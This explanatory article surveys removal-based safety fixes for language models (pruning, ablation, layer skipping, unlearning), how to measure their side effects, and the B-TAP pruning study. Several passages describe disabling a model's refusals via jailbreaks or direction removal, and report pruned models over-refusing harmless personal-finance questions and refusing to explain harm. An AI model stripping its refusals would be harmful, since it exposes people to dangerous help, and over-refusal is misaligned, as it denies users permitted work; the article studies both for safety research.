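# Side effects of making language models safer by removing parts of them, and how to audit for them

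## Removing parts of a language model to change its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. When a trained model does something its developers do not want, such as answering requests for malware or inventing facts, they usually train it further. They can instead remove part of the model by setting some of the weights to zero, switching off part of the network while it runs, or skipping a layer. A removal fix is any such change made to stop an unwanted behaviour, which is called the target behaviour.

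Developers tend to judge a fix by whether it changes the behaviour it targets. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that a change to a model can also shift its style, persona or coherence. They add that fixed benchmarks are badly suited to catching unexpected changes, because they measure only what somebody chose in advance. Most of what researchers know about the side effects of removal comes from open models of about 1 to 32 billion weights, because outsiders can edit only a model they can download.

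### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Inside a transformer, each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that starts out as a representation of the token itself and that every layer changes by adding to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, also called an MLP. Each block computes an output from the current state of the stream and adds that output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as

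$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the blocks. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block.) After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

Parts of a language model are easy to remove because the model adds their outputs together. If one output is deleted, the rest still add up to a vector of the right size, so the model still produces text, though the text may be poor. Every block computes its output from what earlier blocks have added, so deleting one output changes the later ones. Sometimes these changes partly make up for the loss, an effect that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes as self-repair.

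A component is any part of the model that can be removed. The smallest is a single weight, which is one entry in one of the model's matrices. A neuron is a unit inside a feed-forward block that computes one number, its activation, from the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention block, and carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some models have several feed-forward blocks in a layer instead of one. These are called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The largest component is a whole layer.

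A language model has far more neurons than heads or feed-forward blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models of 2 to 4 billion weights, which had between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. "Removing one component" can therefore mean anything from changing one of several billion weights to deleting a sixteenth of the network's depth.

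### Ways of taking something out

Pruning permanently sets weights to zero, or deletes components, in the stored model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used it to target harmful answers. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the model's loss on a set of such answers, which estimates how much less likely the model would be to produce them if that weight were zero. They then zeroed the highest-scoring weights, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

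The same idea works for neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code. They ranked neurons by their activity on code relative to general text, then deleted the highest-ranked ones by zeroing the weights into and out of each neuron.

Ablation switches off a component by replacing its output. For example, the software running the model can ablate an attention head by replacing the head's output with a different vector, which leaves the stored weights unchanged.

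Skipping a layer is simpler still, since the stream just passes to the next layer unchanged. There is also a milder version. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping*, wanted to reduce false statements without losing everything a layer contributes, so they blended the stream after layer *j* with the stream before it:

$$h_j \leftarrow \alpha\, h_j + (1-\alpha)\, h_{j-1}$$

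When α is 1, nothing changes, and when α is 0, the model skips the layer. Their method recomputes α each time, but at the setting they found best, α stays within 0.003 of 0.5, so in practice the method averages the states before and after the layer.

Other fixes remove a concept that isn't located in any single component. Some concepts correspond to a direction in the space of stream vectors, and researchers have found such a direction for refusal, the act of declining a request. If φ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, replacing $h$ with $h - (\varphi^\top h)\varphi$ removes the part of the stream vector along φ and leaves the rest unchanged. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal need not be the only way a model represents it.

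Unlearning is further training or editing that aims to make a model lose specific knowledge or behaviour. The developer supplies a forget set of examples to unlearn and a retain set of examples the model should handle as before. Training typically uses a combined objective that worsens performance on the forget set while preserving behaviour on the retain set. Unlearning counts as removal because of its purpose, although nobody can identify which part of the model was removed.

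### When a fix acts, and why developers want one

A permanent edit is saved in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the file gets the fix, and undoing it requires the original weights. An edit at inference, while the model is running, is made by the surrounding software, and the operator can remove it at any time. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count this reversibility among the main advantages of inference-time edits, along with needing no optimisation. They also warn of side effects when the edited component serves several functions.

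Some inference-time edits are always on and affect every answer the model gives, while others apply only when a detector triggers them. The layer-blending method of Li and colleagues is of the second kind. At each token, and for each layer in roughly the upper half of the network, it computes what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. It blends the layer only if the latest change in that prediction runs sharply against the change before it. An edit triggered by a detector can harm only the text on which it fires, so its side effects depend on how often the detector is wrong as well as on what the removal does.

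Removing parts of a model is also attractive because it can be cheap. Pochinkov and Schoots cite an estimate that several training-based unlearning methods cost 2% to 9% as much as training the model again, which is expensive for a large model. They ran their own pruning experiments on a single consumer graphics card. It is also reasonable to guess that a fix that changes a hundred-thousandth of the weights will disturb little else. This guess needs testing, because the number of weights removed is a poor guide to how many abilities depended on them.

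### What to put in the gap

Oskin (2026) observes in *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so anyone who ablates a component has to choose a replacement for that output.

Suppose a head always adds about 3 to one coordinate of the stream, say 2.5 on some texts and 3.5 on others. Zero ablation replaces that value with 0, which the later layers never received in training. Mean ablation replaces it with 3, the average over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the head's value on some other input, such as 2.5 or 3.5. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a constant chosen by optimisation to do the least damage to the model's performance.

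Zero is the crudest of these values. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that zero can be so unusual that it may itself act as a signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing is harsh because zeroing even an irrelevant head can push later components outside their normal range. Means and resampled values are gentler, but they also remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete the information that varies between inputs and keep whatever is constant. The head in the example would still add its 3. If an unwanted behaviour depends on that constant part, mean ablation will not remove it.

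The choice of replacement seems to matter more when more of the model is removed. Oskin tested all three common replacements on a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system. Replacing the components that mattered most to a prediction changed that prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When Oskin instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that two studies of large removals may not be measuring the same thing if they used different replacements.

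Replacing removed parts with zeros is mainly a problem for heads and whole blocks, and hardly one for single weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeros with the average of the whole weight matrix in a 1-billion-weight model and found almost no difference, since that average is itself close to zero. Zero is also a normal value for many feed-forward neurons, which are inactive on most inputs.

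### Damage at three distances

Collateral damage is any unwanted change outside the target behaviour. To find it, a tester has to measure the model's performance on the target behaviour, on closely related material, and on unrelated abilities. The pruning experiment by Orgad and colleagues provides an example of each.

The researchers aimed to reduce harmful answers under jailbreaks, which are inputs or procedures that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Harmfulness scores fell sharply, but a low score can reflect different outcomes. Some pruned models went back to refusing, but when the researchers had also disabled a model's ability to refuse, it often produced incoherent text.

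Closely related material is legitimate but shares a topic or form with the target. The pruned models declined more of this material, refusing more harmless questions about personal finance than before pruning. On less related tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, they kept most of their performance, and the largest loss was in following instructions.

Distant damage can be more severe. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two of the sixteen layers of a small Llama model to save computation, and the model's score for function calling (writing a correct request to an outside tool) fell to zero.

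### The measures

Retention is the edited model's score divided by the unedited model's score on the same test. A retention of 0.9 means that the model kept nine tenths of its score. The ratio is convenient for comparing tests with different scales, but it flatters a model wherever guessing earns points. The same small Llama model kept 0.76 of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which sounds like moderate damage. But its score before the cut was only 0.32, and random guessing among four options earns 0.25. Dhoka and colleagues therefore also subtract the guessing score κ from both sides of the ratio:

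$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - \kappa}{s_{\text{unedited}} - \kappa}$$

The corrected figure was −0.05. Whatever knowledge the test had been able to detect was gone.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal is declining harmless ones. Both need to be measured, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. Dhoka and colleagues gave each model 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts, then averaged the share of unsafe prompts it refused with the share of harmless prompts it answered. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.5 on this measure. Their program counted a response as a refusal if its opening contained one of 27 set phrases. This shortcut is common, but it counts gibberish from a damaged model as an answer.

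Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

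Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group *m*, $n$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is perfect. Take an invented test of 200 questions with three groups:

| Answers in group | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.55 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
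| 50 | 0.75 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.0750 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10, and the model got 140 of 200 questions right. Suppose that after a removal the model still gets 140 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Its accuracy is still 0.70, but its ECE has risen to 0.25. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*. When they removed attention layers from five models, calibration could change considerably while accuracy stayed stable.

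All these measures compare an edited model with the original, and almost any large enough removal will lower some of them. A size-matched random control is a second copy of the original model, with the same number of components of the same kind removed at random, that is given the same tests. Comparing the two edited models' results shows how much of the effect comes from the developer's choice of components and how much from the number removed.

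## Why removing one component disturbs others

Removing a component can cause side effects in several ways. The component may have served functions besides the unwanted one. Functions elsewhere in the network may have depended on its output. The value that replaces its output may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Later components may also change their outputs in response, which can hide the damage or add to it.

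### Several functions in one component

A model's stream vectors typically have a few thousand coordinates, but the model has to represent far more concepts than that. It can fit them in by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A neuron or weight that contributes to one direction then contributes to several concepts, so removing it affects all of them.

Some algebra shows what an overlap costs. Take the edit that removes a direction φ from the stream, and suppose another concept has the direction ψ, also of length 1. If the stream holds one unit of ψ and nothing else, a later layer that measures the stream along ψ gets 1 before the edit. Afterwards it gets

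$$\psi^\top\left(\psi - (\varphi^\top\psi)\,\varphi\right) = 1 - (\varphi^\top\psi)^2$$

The overlap $\varphi^\top\psi$ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Deleting one concept's direction removes 1% of a second concept's signal if their overlap is 0.1, and 25% if it is 0.5. A single slight overlap therefore does little harm, but the risk grows when many directions are deleted, or one that has close neighbours. If related concepts tend to have similar directions, this would also explain why a fix might damage material close to its target first.

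How much a real model shares its weights between functions seems to depend on the function. With their pruning method, B-TAP, Orgad and colleagues could remove much of a model's harmful answering with little damage to its other abilities, but they could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way. Even where the method worked, the pruned models refused more often, so the researchers concluded that some of the deleted weights normally inhibit refusal.

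### Lost support

A component can affect a model's answer indirectly. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output vector adds to a token's logit. Its total effect is how much removing it changes that logit once all later layers have recomputed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al.) measured both for every layer of a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a given athlete plays. Early layers had almost no direct effect but large total effects, because later layers used what they had added.

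Researchers have traced such dependence in detail in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and researchers usually measure its performance by the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Earlier research traced the task to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to keep attention off "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

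In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with no repeated name. They tested all 36 pairs of one head that helps detect the repetition and one that uses the result. In every pair, removing either head reduced the other's effect. Editing an early head can therefore partly disable unedited later heads, along with anything else those later heads do with the same information.

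### Damage from the replacement value

Removing a component also disturbs the network by changing the residual stream, whatever the component did. For example, before computing the logits, a transformer divides the stream vector by a number proportional to its length. If removing a head shortens the vector, the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the three common replacements on one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with zeros shortened the stream on all of these tokens, while means did so on 98.75% and resampled values on 90.66%. They also zeroed a head in the model's last layer. On some tokens this raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been pushing that logit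 up. No other component came after this head, so only the rescaling can have caused the rise. Zeros did not have such an extreme effect on every head, but the researchers still advise avoiding them or holding the scale fixed during the test.

Another problem is that an activation of zero may itself carry information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. The midpoint, 4, gives no information about which statement the model is processing. Zero is on the "false" side of the midpoint and four times as far from it as 3 is, so zeroing the neuron would send later layers an exaggerated signal for "false".

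Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turn this into a general measure. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a component's values on two matched prompts, and Δ its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first. Replacing its value on the first prompt with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 substitutes the value from the other prompt. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose when using zeroing, mean replacement or resampling. In the invented example, zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −4. Mean replacement gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for a given pair, especially when the two values are close. The dose from resampling depends on which other prompt supplies the value.

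Removing a component can cause damage through the loss of its function or through the disturbance to the residual stream. To separate the two, a tester can disturb the stream by the same amount without removing the component's function. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image model, using disturbances that match a removed block's effect in size and position but are unrelated to what the block computed. The rest of the network compensated for the loss of the block's content, and the size of the disturbance did not explain the response. A size-matched random control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen components, is weaker because the two removals may change the stream by very different amounts.

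### Compensation by later components

McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. The logit of the model's preferred token usually fell by much less than the layer's direct effect, which is how far it would have fallen if nothing else had changed. Often a later attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower this logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they accounted for 92% of the variation in how later layers' direct effects changed. Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

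These were whole layers and a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B and averaged the results over one million tokens of the text used to train it. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads showed some repair on average, including heads in other model families, but the repair was incomplete and varied erratically between tokens. Sometimes the network recovered hardly anything, and sometimes it overcorrected, so the prediction improved after the removal. For some heads, the direct effect did not predict the result of removal. Self-repair can also be negative when later components do worse after a removal, which is called downstream breakage, but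 the study did not pursue this case.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that when an attention head is removed, the model's final rescaling step (LayerNorm) makes up for roughly 30% of the head's direct effect on average, a figure the paper gives only as a rough indication. A few neurons that normally oppose the head's contribution also oppose it less once the head is gone, which restores some of the lost effect. The paper suggests that this self-repair probably has no single explanation.

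Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate for a removed one are already active in the intact model. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured 81 later components or directions whose weights relate to truth or falsity. Of these, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, rather than staying flat and then jumping, as a backup that switched on only after a failure would. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights, which push the answer in the opposite direction to the verdict neurons. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. On this account, removing a component reduces the opposition from its counterweights. This explanation fits their True/False task well,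 but it may not hold for longer answers, because they chose directions with readable meanings and examined a single answer token. If they are right, a fix that happens to delete a counterweight would strengthen the behaviour it opposes.

Components often oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The next layer opposed the earlier layer's output more when they scaled that output up and less when they scaled it down. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added output in the missing direction instead. The researchers caution that such states never occur in normal use. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it cannot explain all self-repair.

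Compensation may also weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the Mary-and-John task on six Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion weights. They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 logits to the margin. In the smallest model, the rest of the network supplied about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly higher than before. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 stayed lost. The heads that normally suppress the answer subtracted about 1.1 logits from the smallest model's margin and 0.2 from the largest model's, so the smallest could recover more by reducing that suppression. A similar trend appeared in the OPT model family. The evidence comes from one retrieval task in older models, but it is a reason not to assume that a removal that did little harm in a small model will do as little in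 a large one.

A component can be important even if removing it has little effect, because other components can compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. But which heads count as backups depends partly on the measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present.

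### Estimating the damage from gradients

Nobody can test billions of weights by removing them one at a time, so pruning methods often estimate the effect of each removal. Let $L$ be the model's loss on some set of texts, which is high when the model finds them improbable. For a small change δ in a weight $w$, the loss changes by about δ times its gradient, $\partial L/\partial w$. Setting the weight to zero is a change of $\delta = -w$, so

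$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This is the first-order score, apart from the sign. Orgad and colleagues use $w \cdot \partial L/\partial w$ without the minus, so a negative score marks a weight whose removal would make the harmful answers less likely. The method takes little compute because one forward and one backward pass through the network score every weight.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight goes to zero. If the loss curves, the first term left out is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2\,\partial^2 L/\partial w^2$. Removing two weights together also adds a cross term, $w_1 w_2\,\partial^2 L/\partial w_1 \partial w_2$, which depends on both weights. Adding up their first-order scores misses this term even if each score is exactly right.

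Suppose two sources can each produce a behaviour, with strengths $a$ and $b$, and the behaviour's overall strength is

$$s = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, the strength is 0.99. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b = 0.1$, so the first-order estimate of the drop in strength from removing the first source is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is correct. The same holds for the second source.

| Removed | Strength left | True loss | Loss predicted by first-order scores |
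| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| One source | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both sources | 0 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

The missing 0.81 is the product $ab$, the part of the behaviour that either source could sustain without the other. If the behaviour is refusing dangerous requests, two fixes that each remove one source would both pass when tested separately, but applying both would leave no refusal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. Inserting the signal of any one of several components can be enough to flip a decision, although removing any one of them does not flip it.

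First-order estimates can fail even more badly on attention. An attention head scores each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0. The gradient with respect to each of the first two scores is zero, so a first-order estimate would rate both as irrelevant.

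The first-order estimate can also be too high. Edin and colleagues describe a network that multiplies an input of 3 by 4 in one place and by 5 in another, then multiplies the two results to get 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 180, but the estimate is 360 because the gradient counts the input's effect once through each factor.

### Removing several components together

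Experiments on trained networks also show that the effect of removing several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the main name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to sort numbers and picked out components that had large gradients but seemed to matter little. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Part of that gap exists simply because the second test removed more components, and the joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points across ten training runs. Ye's models are also tiny, and gradient size, the measure Ye tested, is cruder than weight times gradient. Still, the results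 show that removing components together can be harmful even when removing each one alone looks harmless.

Removing components together can also do less damage than their separate effects suggest. On the Mary-and-John task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the margin by 4.75 when they removed the 26 task heads, but by only 3.68 when they removed all 144 heads. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the task heads were present, but raised it by 1.08 when the task heads were already gone, because the 118 heads then pushed the model towards the wrong name. A component's contribution can therefore change sign depending on what else has been removed.

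The same researchers prove that a component doesn't interact with the rest of the network if everything downstream responds linearly to it, and that the interaction can be larger the more an edit changes the component's output. The effects of small edits should therefore be easier to predict than those of large ones. They also checked 129 transformers compiled from short programs, a kind of model used to test methods for locating functions. The interactions were practically zero in 99 of them, so a method that does well on such models may do much worse on a trained one.

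Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone, yet differ once the main component is gone. No score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can therefore always tell them apart. Gong and colleagues instead measure the effect of removing each remaining component, both with the main component in place and with it removed, and look for components whose effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best gradient method that used only the intact model. The ranking was much less reliable across other mechanisms, where its average correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. The method is practical for attention heads, since each candidate needs only two extra runs over the test texts.

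## Experiments that prune weights and neurons

Pruning can delete single weights, so it is less likely to cause collateral damage than removing a whole head or layer. Engineers have pruned neural networks to make them smaller since at least 1989, but pruning a language model to change what it does is much newer. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to prune away coding ability in 2024, they compared each neuron's activity on code with its activity on general text. Later researchers also compare a target dataset with an ordinary one, but they differ in how they score weights and neurons, and even more in how thoroughly they check for damage afterwards.

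### How B-TAP chooses weights

Orgad and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. To apply their method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), they disabled a model's refusals, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and averaged each weight's first-order score over the answers. They kept the sign of the score so that only weights that help produce harmful answers were candidates for pruning.

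The researchers then scored the same weights on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, from a dataset without safety-related prompts. Here they used the absolute value of the score, since a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction is worth protecting. B-TAP zeroes the weights in the set difference

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

where $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the fraction *q* of weights that contribute most to harmful answers, and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ is the fraction *p* that matter most for ordinary ones. If weights 2, 5 and 9 top the harmful list and weights 1, 5 and 6 top the benign list, B-TAP zeroes 2 and 9 but spares 5.

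The protected list seems to have kept most of the candidate weights from being zeroed. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, *q* was 0.004%, or roughly 300,000 weights, yet the researchers zeroed at most about 80,000. Most of the weights that contributed strongly to harmful answers therefore appear to have mattered for ordinary answers too.

To set *p* and *q*, the researchers tried many combinations on another 100 harmful requests and on TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions that the model answers from memory. They picked the combination with the best TriviaQA accuracy among those that brought the harmfulness score below 0.1. If none did, they picked the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that reduced TriviaQA accuracy by no more than a tenth. This is a sensible way to tune a method, but it means TriviaQA can't also serve as an independent check on side effects.

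### What B-TAP removed and what it damaged

The main experiments used three open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (specific help).

Pruning cut the harmfulness score under one strong jailbreak by 92% to 96%, measured on the requests used for tuning, and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 0.05. The hardest test combined the same jailbreak with disabled refusals and used 150 requests from a different dataset. On that test, the Llama model scored 0.67 before pruning and 0.35 after, and the two pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. So pruning sharply reduced harmful answers, but a determined attacker could still get some. Across five other kinds of attack, pruning reduced harmfulness by 32% to more than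 99%.

The researchers then ran 17 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Instruction following declined the most, and the rest held up fairly well. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the smaller Qwen model. Average accuracy on a group of short reasoning and language tests fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.62 in Qwen, so the models kept 92% and 94% of their original scores. But guessing earns points on these tests. If the average covers the six such tests in the suite, random guessing would score about 0.375, and correcting for it lowers those figures to 80% for Llama and 86% for Qwen. The corrected losses are still modest, but they are two or three times as large as the uncorrected ones.

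Pruning changed refusal far more. The researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a field in which models learn to decline some requests, such as those for insider-trading strategies. Llama refused 2.3% of the harmless questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The two Qwen models almost never refused them. After pruning, however, they began 73.0% and 45.9% of their responses with an apology, which they had never done before, and then usually answered the question. A program that counts phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals would have reported severe over-refusal in all three models, although only Llama refused most of the questions.

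The pruned models also refused to discuss harm. When asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether a request was harmful, the smaller Qwen model refused 91% of the time, up from zero before pruning. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, it refused 99% of the time, up from 1%. Such a model would be useless for content moderation.

### Abilities behind the refusals

To test whether the ability to recognise and explain harm was gone or just hidden by refusals, Orgad and colleagues bypassed the refusals and measured it again. They also pruned refusal, explanation and detection in turn to see how each removal affected the other abilities. The table shows some of the results. "False alarms" is the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful.

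| Model | Ability pruned | Harmfulness (0–1) | Quality of explanations (1–5) | False alarms | TriviaQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion | None | 0.55 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| | Harmful answers | 0.04 | 4.2 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| | Refusal | 0.73 | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| | Explanation | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | None | 0.17 | 5.0 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| | Harmful answers | 0.00 | 3.9 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
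| | Refusal | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| | Explanation | 0.51 | 3.7 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| | Detection | 0.07 | 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The researchers conclude that pruning a model to prevent harmful answers leaves its understanding of harm largely intact. This fits Llama's explanations well but Qwen's less well, since Qwen's explanation score fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama's ability to detect harm suffered more than its explanations did, and the pruned model labeled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful.

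TriviaQA accuracy hardly changes in any row, even where the damage is severe. After the researchers pruned explanation from Llama, its answers to trivia questions remained coherent, but its text on harmful topics became mostly incoherent, scoring 0.23 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1. That incoherence is also why its harmfulness score looks so good. Pruning detection from Qwen lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 0.03, but it lowered average accuracy on the short reasoning and language tests from 0.66 to 0.51. The researchers found no way to prune detection alone from Llama. As they removed more weights, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together.

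The weight sets for the four abilities barely overlapped, with any two sharing fewer than 3.4% of the weights in either set. Pruning the weights for one ability still affected others, as one would expect if components depend on each other's outputs. A developer therefore can't rule out side effects on an ability by checking that none of the pruned weights are on a list of weights important for it.

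Removing refusal also showed that a model can lose an ability while remaining fluent. With an older, less selective method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights, the Qwen model still wrote clear explanations of why requests were harmful, but many were wrong in ways that a test of coherence would miss. It objected to a request about pirating software by saying that "pirate software" was ambiguous, and to others by citing supposed spelling mistakes.

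### Controls, and the limits of the method

The researchers used an unusually strict random control. In every weight matrix, they zeroed as many randomly chosen weights as B-TAP had, with nearly the same distribution of magnitudes. None of the three random draws changed harmfulness or the benchmark scores. B-TAP's benefit and side effects therefore come from the particular weights it selects, not from the number it removes.

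A second control kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the next group on the list. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less than the original removal, especially under the stronger attacks. It damaged instruction following more than the original removal did in Llama and less in the Qwen models, where it was also much less effective at reducing harmful answers.

B-TAP's failure to isolate factual knowledge is harder to interpret. When the researchers targeted the answers to 1,000 trivia questions, harmful answering declined roughly in step with factual accuracy in all three models. But StrongREJECT gives high scores only to specific and relevant help, and a model that has lost facts can give less of it. The experiment shows that removing knowledge has wide effects, but not whether the two abilities share weights or one depends on the other.

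The model's training also affected how well pruning could remove harmful answers without damaging other abilities. Within the same limit on lost TriviaQA accuracy, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the Llama model with safety training and by 48% in the version without it. With refusals disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness by 12% in a Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Results also varied with size among the Qwen models. The researchers could not separate harmful answers from other abilities in the model with 1.5 billion weights, and could do so in the one with 7 billion only with a significant loss of other abilities. Separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but it comes from four sizes of one family.

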